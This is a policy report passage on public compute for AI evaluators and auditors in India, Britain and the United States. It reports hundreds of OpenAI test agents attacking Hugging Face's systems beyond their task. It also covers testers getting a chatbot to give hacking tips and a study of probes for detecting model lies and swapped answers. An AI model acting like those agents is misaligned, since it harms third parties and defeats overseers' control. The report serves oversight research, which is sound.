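The Indian government decided against a general AI law for now. In its November 2025 guidelines, which Park quotes, it says existing laws can govern the uses of AI and the current risks do not require a separate statute. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for developing AI, therefore supplies computing without a law that defines who is entitled to it. The government can quickly change the price or the list of eligible users without amending an AI statute, but users have little protection if it cuts the budget.

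*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, classes the Mission's compute vouchers as "market-based provision". The state pays part of the price of time on a commercial provider's machines. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes an online marketplace for researchers, students and entrepreneurs that was still at an early stage in August 2025. It does not report how many chips the marketplace offered, what an hour cost, or how much time went to universities and to safety work. Without those figures, nobody can judge how far the scheme has narrowed the compute divide. Even a large number of chips would not show that the divide had narrowed, because start-ups could be using most of them.

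The share of the price that users still pay also matters. Suppose a GPU-hour costs $2 and the state pays half. An academic group that needs 50,000 GPU-hours, the size of the model application to NAIRR, would still have to find $50,000. Most of the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could not have paid this because they had no cloud budget. A discount helps a start-up with investors much more than a doctoral student, so a scheme meant to reach universities has to cover the full price for some of them or add a research grant.

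### Vouchers compared with public machines

The main criticism of vouchers and rental subsidies is that the public money goes to the cloud companies that already dominate the market. Davies and Vipra warn of "simply subsidising incumbent companies" and point out that vouchers leave a country dependent on the same suppliers. When the money runs out, the state has no machines, and it may also have paid more, since Khandelwal and colleagues found that renting a machine for five years cost far more than buying it.

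Supporters of renting can reply that it delivers capacity sooner, as South Korea's timetable shows. In April 2025 the ministries planned to rent 2,600 GPUs immediately, but expected to need the rest of the year to secure 10,000 of their own and about two years to open the national centre. The centre would not help researchers test this year's models if companies had withdrawn them before it opened.

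The Korean budgets also give a rough idea of what speed costs. Renting came to about 66 million won per GPU, and securing the 10,000 came to 146 million won per GPU, including servers and the software to run them. If the rental money covered one year, renting would become the more expensive choice after

146 ÷ 66 ≈ 2.2 years.

If it covered only part of a year, that point would come sooner. Electricity and staff costs would push that point back, because an owner pays for them separately. Renting therefore makes most sense for the first year or two, while a public cluster is being planned and built.

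Speed is a weaker argument for subsidising the use of private GPUs when chips are scarce. If the owners already have customers for all their GPUs, a subsidy moves the chips from one user to another and may push up the price. The country gains capacity only if providers buy more chips because they expect public money.

Public ownership doesn't fully resolve the criticism about incumbents either, because a state that builds its own cluster still has to buy the chips, usually from Nvidia. Davies and Vipra caution that AI-focused public clusters can also entrench monopolies unless the government uses its purchases to shape the market. South Korea is attempting to do so, and plans for Korean chips to make up as much as half of its national centre by 2030. Researchers may then get hardware that runs existing software less well.

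Whether public machines or vouchers are better for safety research depends on what researchers want to test. Davies and Vipra list AI safety research as a good use of AI-focused public machines, but don't list it for vouchers. A public cluster suits work on open models, but closed models usually require API access. A voucher that researchers could spend on any company's models would pay for that access without giving the company under study a say in who receives it.

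A government could both own a cluster for open models and pay for API credits, but it would have to decide who gets access to either. Davies and Vipra recommend that governments consider attaching conditions to the use of public compute. One condition could be that users publish their safety findings.

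## Government evaluators in Britain and the United States

Governments need access to compute to check what AI companies tell them. Britain and the United States each set up an office in 2023 to test advanced models. The British office has priority access to public supercomputers. The American office has a small budget and relies on other agencies and on the companies whose models it tests. Neither office can force a company to hand over a model, so both depend on companies agreeing to testing.

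### What a state evaluator computes

Evaluators usually need few chips of their own to test a model before release, because the model stays on the developer's machines and they send it requests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), which houses the American office, says developers often give the office access to versions with reduced safeguards or none, so testers can see what the model would do for someone who had got past them. Testers also attack the safeguards, which depends more on skilled people than on chips. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how British testers got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours.

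Agents need much more compute. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that a model's performance increasingly depends on its scaffolding, the software and tools around it, so evaluators have to try many set-ups to find out what it can do at its best. Suppose an office gives an agent 100 tasks in 10 set-ups and repeats each combination 50 times. If each run occupies one chip for an hour, the test takes

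100 × 10 × 50 = 50,000 GPU-hours,

the size of the model application to NAIRR.

Someone then has to read the results. Evaluators go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning, IFP explains, to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. At 200 pages per run, this test would produce 10 million pages. One person reading a page every two minutes would need about 190 working years, so an office has to use AI models to read most of it. Ten million pages are roughly 7 billion tokens. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, would need

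2 × 100 × 10^9 × 7 × 10^9 = 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP,

or about 1,000 GPU-hours at 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Reading the logs therefore costs only about 2% as much as producing them. It is still a good reason for an office to have its own chips, because sending the logs to a company's model could show that company how a competitor's product fails.

Owning or controlling chips matters most for training experimental models, for example to test whether a training method produces hidden behaviour. Training ten models with 8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each would take about 67,000 GPU-hours, based on the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

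### Britain's research machines

The British government's Future of Compute Review (2023) recommended the AI Research Resource (AIRR) as a way to narrow the compute divide. AIRR's main machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,444 H100s, according to *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), a government call for research projects. Isambard-AI and Dawn, a smaller system at Cambridge, made up AIRR's first phase, which cost £300 million.

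Isambard-AI has more GPUs than all the NAIRR machines listed in January 2026 combined, and they are newer on average. But it is only about 0.3% of the size of OpenAI's fleet, by Epoch AI's median estimate. The British government has committed £1 billion to increase the country's compute twenty-fold in five years (*AIRR Compute Opportunity*, 2025). UKRI, the public body that funds British research, lists up to £250 million more for cloud computing through AIRR.

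Running day and night, Isambard-AI could supply

5,444 × 8,760 ≈ 47.7 million GPU-hours a year.

UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026), which closed in July, offered up to 8 million GPU-hours, or about a sixth of a year's capacity. Academics, companies and public bodies could each ask for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months. The smallest award was as big as the application that NAIRR presented as a good example. The call could support 160 projects of that size or five of the maximum size. It provided no money for salaries.

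Applicants review up to five of one another's proposals each, and anyone who misses the review deadline loses their own application. UKRI sorts the proposals into three tiers by quality, allocates compute to the top tier first, and uses a partial lottery where necessary to choose among good applications. A lottery may help newcomers, since reviewers can't always favour the best-known group. But the criteria also include previous use of GPUs, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

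AI safety was not among the call's six priority areas. A project on testing models would have had to qualify as "AI for scientific discovery", which includes new algorithms and software tools, or show that it served a field such as medicine or fusion energy.

Start-ups compete for the same chips. Companies backed by Sovereign AI, a £500 million state investment fund, can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours each on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. In its first three months the fund received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours, more than the machine can supply in 16 months. The fund responded in June by doubling the start-ups' allocation, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). With that much commercial demand, safety research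 could easily lose out unless someone reserves time for it.

### The AI Security Institute's priority

Britain gives its own evaluator, the AI Security Institute, priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of compute in AIRR and the exascale programme, which pays for a larger national supercomputer. AIRR's first phase cost £300 million, so much of the £1.5 billion probably covers machines that came later or have yet to arrive. Priority access also doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of compute, so the figure can't be used to work out how many GPU-hours the institute uses.

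Under the open access call, UKRI and the responsible ministry may pause any user's access to make room for high-priority projects and "urgent national requirements". This rule could help an office that suddenly has a week to test a new model. It could also interrupt a doctoral student's experiment halfway through, though UKRI promises as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling.

The institute had £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year, and DSIT, the science ministry, planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, a cut of 9% before inflation. The institute employs more than 100 technical staff. It has access to models before release and its own supply of chips, so it can do all four kinds of work described above.

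The institute also supports outside researchers with more than £15 million in grants. Its Alignment Project, which began in July 2025, combines grants of up to £1 million with cloud credits from Amazon, whereas a NAIRR award doesn't include research money. But Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so the credits raise the same conflict of interest for researchers who study Anthropic's models as company donations to NAIRR do. The institute could avoid this by giving such projects time on Isambard-AI instead. A separate Challenge Fund pays for work on misuse, human oversight of AI agents and wider risks to society, as Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports.

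### Whether public compute needs conditions

The main criticism of the Future of Compute Review was that it planned the supply of compute but not how to keep its use safe. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, supported the plan for AIRR but called the review a missed opportunity. The review acknowledged the new risks of compute-intensive AI in one short paragraph and made no practical recommendations about them. The five critics worked at research centres on AI and catastrophic risk and, in one case, at OpenAI. They argued that compute is a good target for AI governance because it is concentrated in few places, easy to count and hard to copy.

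They wanted AIRR to attach stricter requirements to larger awards, such as evidence of responsible use or an outside review of the resulting system. Companies would report training runs above a very high threshold, and might later need a licence for them. Cloud providers would have to check the identity of their largest AI customers, as banks do. AIRR would give academics not only chips but also API access to companies' models, because this might let them examine frontier AI more directly.

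AIRR has adopted some conditions since then. Ethical and responsible research is one of the four assessment criteria in the 2026 call, and applicants must explain how they will manage any concerns. They must also name everyone who will use the machine and complete a section on "trusted research and innovation", the British term for protecting research against hostile foreign interests. Users accept UKRI's terms when they log in, and they work within usage quotas.

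These conditions come close to identity checks, but the guidance does not make them stricter for larger awards. A team that asks for 1.4 million GPU-hours answers the same ethics question as one that asks for 50,000. Competing applicants score the answers, and they may know a lot about fusion or proteins but little about the misuse of AI. The call offers only time on Isambard-AI, so it doesn't provide API credits for testing closed models.

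How much this matters depends on what one fears. On Isambard-AI, the largest award would provide about

1.4 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP,

a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Nobody can train a frontier model with that, so a special review of the largest awards would have caught few dangerous projects so far. Retraining an open model to help with hacking or with designing pathogens could take far less than the smallest award. A rule based only on the amount of compute would miss such a project. AIRR would do better to have specialists check proposals in sensitive fields, including engineering biology, whatever their size.

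The argument for tiers will become stronger as AIRR grows. A machine twenty times the size of Isambard-AI could perform 10^26 operations in about 27 days. Whittlestone and colleagues expected their rules to affect only a handful of users, and at that scale reviewing them would cost very little compared with the computing. The rules would also be easier to introduce before any user has planned a project around the new machine.

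### The American center's resources

The American office started as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million federal loan, which makes the British budget almost six times as large. Both ratios are about right at an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

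| | AI Security Institute | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66 million in 2025/26; £60 million planned afterwards | About $15 million in fiscal 2026, including the loan; $27 million requested for 2027 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the institute's staff |
| Compute | Priority on AIRR and the exascale programme | Coordination with other agencies; no guaranteed machine time among its official tasks |
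| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies |

Budgets understate the difference, because the British institute's supercomputers appear to come on top of its £66 million. The American center has to pay for compute out of a much smaller sum. IFP estimated that it would need $84 million a year to carry out everything that the administration's AI Action Plan expects of it. IFP budgeted compute at 8% of the cost of staff and overhead, and outside contracts and grants at 10%. Compute would therefore account for about

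$84 million × 0.08 ÷ 1.18 ≈ $5.7 million,

which at $2 per GPU-hour keeps 325 chips running for a year. Even the fully funded center would thus have only about 6% of the chips in Isambard-AI. That is enough for many agent tests and for some small experimental models, provided that developers run their own closed models for the center.

The administration has asked for much less. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $27 million for the center, up from a base of $11 million, and 34 new positions, including AI researchers and specialists in cyberattacks. Only $1.8 million of the increase is for equipment, which would buy about 60 H100s at the 2024 price if the center spent it all on chips.

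The center makes up for part of this by using models lent by companies and experts from other agencies, who join its tests through the TRAINS Taskforce. ExecutiveGov reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, by the time NIST announced new agreements with developers in May 2026. IFP expects the center to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers with agencies such as the Department of Energy, which has both the specialists and the computers.

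The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes test systems at seven national laboratories, ranging from single processors to hundreds of linked computers. The department's own teams already use some of them to attack AI models to find weaknesses. But the center's task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* mentions only coordination with the department. Unlike the British institute, the center apparently has no right to go first if a laboratory needs its machine for something else. Secure machines may be especially hard to find. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) says shortages of classified compute have delayed or ended AI projects across the government.

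Some evidence suggests that the British institute gets better results. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the institute and none by the American center. But companies choose what to include in those documents, and the center may have reported problems privately. Compute is also only one possible explanation for the difference. Another is leadership turnover at the center, which more chips would not have prevented. The White House removed the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months.

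### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave other agencies the central role in testing models with advanced abilities in cyberattack and cyberdefence. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work on a classified testing process, and they consult NIST, the center's parent, among other bodies. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

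The order identifies these models by their measured abilities, whereas the EU and California start from training compute. This avoids a threshold that becomes outdated, but the government must use compute for testing before it knows whether a model is covered. Under the order's voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. At the rate assumed earlier, 50,000 hour-long runs in 30 days would require about 70 chips running continuously. The order does not specify whether the developer or the government supplies the chips. It rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence.

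The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, outsiders can't tell how much access or computing time companies have agreed to give.

The center kept its job of leading unclassified evaluations, including those on biological and chemical weapons, which the order's tests do not cover. However, Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. Senator Budd's office asked the White House about those reports on June 26 (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). The center's website does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released on June 16, so the halt may not have been immediate or complete. In its budget request, NIST had planned to judge the center by the number of evaluations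 it published, with a target of eight in 2027 if Congress granted the requested increase and four if it didn't.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. But a public evaluator is useful to universities and legislators partly because they can read its findings. If only the government and the developer see the results, public money buys less independent knowledge about AI, however many chips the evaluator has.

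In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had informally asked the center's officials to report to one of its offices. Critics fear that political pressure could change or suppress findings, while others hope that the center will gain influence and money. The British institute is also close to its government, since its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI. Closeness alone is therefore a poor measure of independence, and the ability to publish results that embarrass the government is a better one.

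In June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Obernolte that would give the center a firmer position by establishing it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the bill would raise the center's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed, compared with $100 million in the draft Great American AI Act. The bill also calls for a study of whether the center should leave NIST. Some legislators have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, which would bring it closer to large computers but also to a department that develops AI itself.

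### Governments that develop AI

The Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to train AI models for science on federal data and supercomputers. Several of its laboratories have or expect very large machines. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) announced two new AI systems at Argonne National Laboratory, one of them the department's largest. That system, Solstice, is to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Even if each did only as much useful work as an H100, they would reach California's threshold in

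10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2,500,000 seconds,

or 29 days. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's planned Discovery machine will also train models for scientific problems, according to the Department of Energy.

Laboratories use companies' models too. In 2025, Los Alamos began running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, according to the agency in charge of nuclear weapons (NNSA 2025). Data can also flow back to the companies. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* explains that the laboratories' simulations produce measurements that exist nowhere else and could help train better models. A company that uses such data in a commercial model has the same legal duties as with any other data. A model that a laboratory trains and keeps is a harder case.

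Frontier AI rules mostly don't cover a model trained by a national laboratory. The June order sets up a voluntary framework for "AI developers" and does not mention the government's own models. SB 53 applies to a "person" who trains a frontier model, which could in principle include the contractors that run most national laboratories, such as the University of California, which runs Berkeley Lab. But states generally cannot regulate federal operations without Congress's consent, and in *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988) the Supreme Court extended that protection to federally owned plants run by private contractors. A laboratory would therefore have a strong defence if California asked it for a safety framework. The EU AI Act's exemptions for research and defence would probably cover such a model, and a laboratory that never put it on the European market would face little legal risk under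 the Act anyway.

Government laboratories have other forms of oversight, and those that design nuclear weapons have more experience guarding secrets than any AI company. These safeguards protect against theft better than against unintended behavior, because a model trained for cyber operations could act in ways its makers did not intend even if well guarded. The center leads only unclassified evaluations, and the NSA, which runs the classified ones, may want to use such a model itself.

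The president could deal with much of this without new legislation by ordering federal laboratories to notify a separate testing office before any training run above a set size and to let it test the resulting model. The office would need staff with security clearances and time on a secure machine that the laboratory doesn't control. In August 2026 NIST, the center's parent agency, joined the Genesis Mission with projects on manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026), so it now takes part in the programme that the office would have to check.

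## The investigation at OpenAI and what auditors need

Auditors outside government usually have even less compute than the public evaluators, so they depend more on the companies they examine. The best-documented case is an investigation that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, carried out at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In July, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in detail what OpenAI gave the investigators and what they lacked.

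### Six days on site

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood conducted the investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between July 29 and August 16. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data.

OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. It also provided about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and its written reasoning. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was 5 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the transcripts contained

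1,300 × 5,000,000 = 6.5 billion tokens,

far more than three people could read in six days.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI supplied the API credits for free. METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 of credits, 25 times the $16,000 of tokens in one of NAIRR's example requests. At $2 per GPU-hour, the same sum would rent 200,000 GPU-hours, enough for four awards the size of NAIRR's larger model application. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than $400,000 if METR counted them at the prices customers pay.

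The investigators used the credits to sort the messages by purpose, search every transcript for particular kinds of behaviour, and trace messages back to the agents that wrote them. They then checked selected passages themselves. According to METR, a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the same time without AI help.

Speed mattered as well as money. OpenAI first limited the investigators to 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. Reading 6.5 billion tokens once takes about 2 hours and 40 minutes at the first limit but only 16 minutes at the last, which let the investigators correct a badly worded question and rerun it several times in a day. OpenAI also switched off filters that had blocked some of their requests because the material concerned cyberattacks. An outsider who bought $400,000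 of credits could not count on getting the higher limits or having the filters switched off.

### What the credits could not buy

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators couldn't query. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could study what the model had done but not test how it would behave in other circumstances.

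This ruled out evidence from experiments, such as changing the task and running the model many times to find out whether the agents would have done something worse. That question was outside the agreed scope, as was how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a broader pattern. Even with a wider scope, more credits for GPT-5.6 Sol would not have shown how a different model behaves.

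OpenAI had a good reason to lock the model away, since the model had just taken part in an attack. A company could still keep such a model on isolated machines and let investigators run supervised experiments there. The company would have to set aside chips for this, so a rule about access to a dangerous model also has to address compute.

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems for data, so they had to request data sets, and OpenAI decided how to assemble them. For the first two visits, it provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, it ran a broader search and provided 1,196, some of which were in the first set. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. The result suggested that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.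 This is a good check for other auditors to use because it takes little effort and doesn't rely on the company's description of its own data. It would still miss activity that was absent from both the messages and the transcripts.

### A model that reads the evidence about itself

OpenAI supplied the access, the compute and the model used to read the evidence. It also chose the dates the investigation covered, added one of the seven questions, and had the right to redact any non-public information.

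GPT-5.6 Sol was an odd choice to read the transcripts, because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on it. METR reports that the agents analysing the transcripts made mistakes, and that one left out a large amount of data when it drew a chart. They often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, so their summaries may have been too charitable. METR didn't notice any of them lying, but wasn't confident that it would have.

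Another model could have done some of the reading. An open model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would need about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 900 GPU-hours, to read the transcripts once. Fifty readings would take 45,000 GPU-hours, which a single award of 50,000 GPU-hours would cover. Public compute could therefore have let the investigators work without OpenAI's credits or model. However, OpenAI would have had to let the transcripts leave its premises or let outsiders bring in their own machines, and an open model might have analysed them less well. A compromise that would use less compute is to have a second model read a sample of the transcripts and compare its answers with the first model's.

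### METR's policy and its critics

METR doesn't take payment from the companies it assesses. According to its website, most of its income comes from donations, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But it uses "significant free tokens" from those companies for evaluations, research and engineering. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has acknowledged that the organisation is not immune from conflicting incentives, citing free model access as an example. Several companies provide this access even when METR isn't evaluating their models.

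There is a case for treating credits differently from cash. They can't be used for expenses such as rent, and refusing them in an investigation of this size would have meant finding $400,000 elsewhere at short notice. But an organisation that uses free tokens in much of its research could lose a lot if several companies withdrew them, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with all those companies, including any it isn't currently assessing.

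The best evidence that the relationship matters comes from METR, which wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies. The investigators also knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its claims and conclusions.

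METR was able to report that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack while recognising that it was outside their task, and OpenAI provided more data when the investigators found gaps. Except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. It limited the public report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private report to OpenAI had more than a hundred. Readers outside the company therefore have less material to check METR's interpretation against.

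Gyges (2026) makes the critics' case most bluntly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too close to the industry, has too few staff, and has only authority that companies can revoke. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. A financial auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges was writing about a plan to place METR staff inside Anthropic, but the point about revocable authority applies equally to the investigation at OpenAI, which took place at OpenAI's invitation.

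*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on catastrophic risks from AI. These critics tend to worry that evaluators will exaggerate dangers, whereas Gyges worries that they will go easy on companies. Having more evaluators, with different backgrounds and their own resources, would help with both problems, but this is hard to achieve while an investigation needs a six-figure gift from the company involved.

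### More access, with more redactions

Companies have offered evaluators deeper access since the summer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The announcement says evaluators need to be independent, which includes not owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Yet EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the team of six with equipment and workspace and can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of operational independence, although it is reasonable for a company to insist that visitors use its own secure laptops.

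The first results show that access inside a company doesn't automatically produce evidence for the public. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgment on the central question.

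OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

### Trading access against data and compute

If companies resist giving access, auditors might ask for something else instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested when such a substitute works. They simulated three kinds of audit and varied three resources: how much of the model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries they could make, and how large a tool they could use to analyse the answers.

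The tool is a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit using examples with known answers. In one task, it takes a model's reply and estimates whether the reply is a lie. Goyal and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of resources, repeated each combination 64 times with different random choices, and measured how well the probes did on examples not used in training.

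The results form a surface, P(a, n, p), which gives the best audit quality that a probe achieves with access a, n queries and probe size p. A level curve connects all the combinations with the same quality, like a contour line on a map. If one curve includes both high access with few queries and low access with many queries, an auditor can replace some of the access with data. Goyal and colleagues call such resources fungible. If adding queries never improves audit quality, more data can't make up for less access or a smaller probe.

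#### Fairness

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. If a model approves 60% of applicants in one group and 40% in the other, the gap is 0.20. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and measured how far the probe's estimates were from the true gaps, on average.

A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With larger probes, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10.

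Some simple statistics help explain why queries matter so much here. Suppose a model approves about half the people in each group. If an auditor compares the approval rates of 50 people from each, the typical random error in the difference is

√(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10.

With two people from each group, it is 0.50. The probes can do better than this because they learn from many other models, but they face the same problem. The fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see enough outputs gains little from looking inside the model. Companies that want to protect trade secrets can therefore offer queries instead of internal access without making this kind of audit much worse.

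#### Swapped answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A company could do this to hide unfair or dangerous behaviour from a tester who sees only the answers. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers and scored each probe by the probability that it rated a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

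Probes given only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of how much data or compute they had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer closest to the output added another 0.06, and the layer closest to the input added 0.05. The layer in between added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only for probes with enough access. Beyond the smallest probes, extra size rarely helped.

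No amount of compute could replace access in this experiment. The classifiers took only five input values each, so the exact scores are weak evidence about language models. But any auditor who receives only answers has to trust that they came from the right model and the right input. A rule that gives auditors only API credits, however generous, does not solve this problem.

#### Lies

The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models were instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and then judged whether statements were true or false. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the user's question and the reply, but not the instruction. The table shows the average scores, on the same scale as in the second task.

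| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. More data therefore made up for much of the missing access, but not all of it. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

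A company that refuses to hand over its model's weights might agree to provide the values from one layer, and these results suggest that this would give the auditor most of the benefit. The access an auditor should ask for depends on the model, though. Probes using just the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral's model, where the deeper layers also helped.

The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With all the data and access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included denying knowledge of an answer when a user stated a harmful intention. In another kind, a model under similar pressure picked a different answer from its usual one. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 on these lies, no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts of the original lies often slightly lowered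 the scores on new ones. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned features specific to one kind of lie.

Investigators rarely know in advance what kind of deception they are looking for, so 0.67 is the more relevant figure for them. Even a detector with a high score can produce mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest replies, and one reply in 1,000 is a lie. Among 100,000 replies, it catches 90 lies and flags 9,990 honest replies. Someone then has to check all 10,080 flagged replies, more than 99% of which are honest.

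#### Why this does not price an investigation

"Compute" in these experiments means the number of parameters in the probe, which was never more than 200,000. In the lie-detection task, the largest probe had about 30,000. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per example, one training pass over 3,000 transcripts takes

6 × 30,000 × 3,000 = 5.4 × 10^8 operations,

which a modern chip at full speed finishes in about a millionth of a second. One AI reading of the transcripts at OpenAI would take more than two trillion times as much, under the assumptions above. The finding that extra compute helps little in lie detection therefore doesn't mean that METR could have managed with fewer credits.

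API credits buy much of what the study calls data, because every query to a closed model uses tokens, so the results support giving auditors more credits. In lie detection without internal access, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised the score by 0.17, nearly as much as adding one hidden layer did with 100 transcripts. But the credits have to be for the model under audit. METR's credits were for GPT-5.6 Sol, so they gave the investigators no new data on the internal model that ran most of the agents.

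The study has other limits. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers, and the third used benchmark data rather than a live company system. Many of the charts show the best of 64 runs, which is better than an auditor with one attempt should expect. But a different audit method might do more with the same resources, as the study points out. The exact exchange rates will probably not carry over to frontier models. The general conclusion, that the right mix of resources depends on what the auditor is trying to find out, is much more likely to hold.

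### What a rule should specify

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for matching resources to audits, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors at the lowest level largely accept what a company tells them, while those at the highest could detect a deliberate and well-funded attempt to deceive them. The paper gives its cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

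| Level | Typical length | Typical access | Estimated cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, and some non-public information | $300,000–$600,000 | Auditors disclose conflicts of interest |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, records of compute use, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Auditors also need diverse sources of revenue and cooling-off periods |
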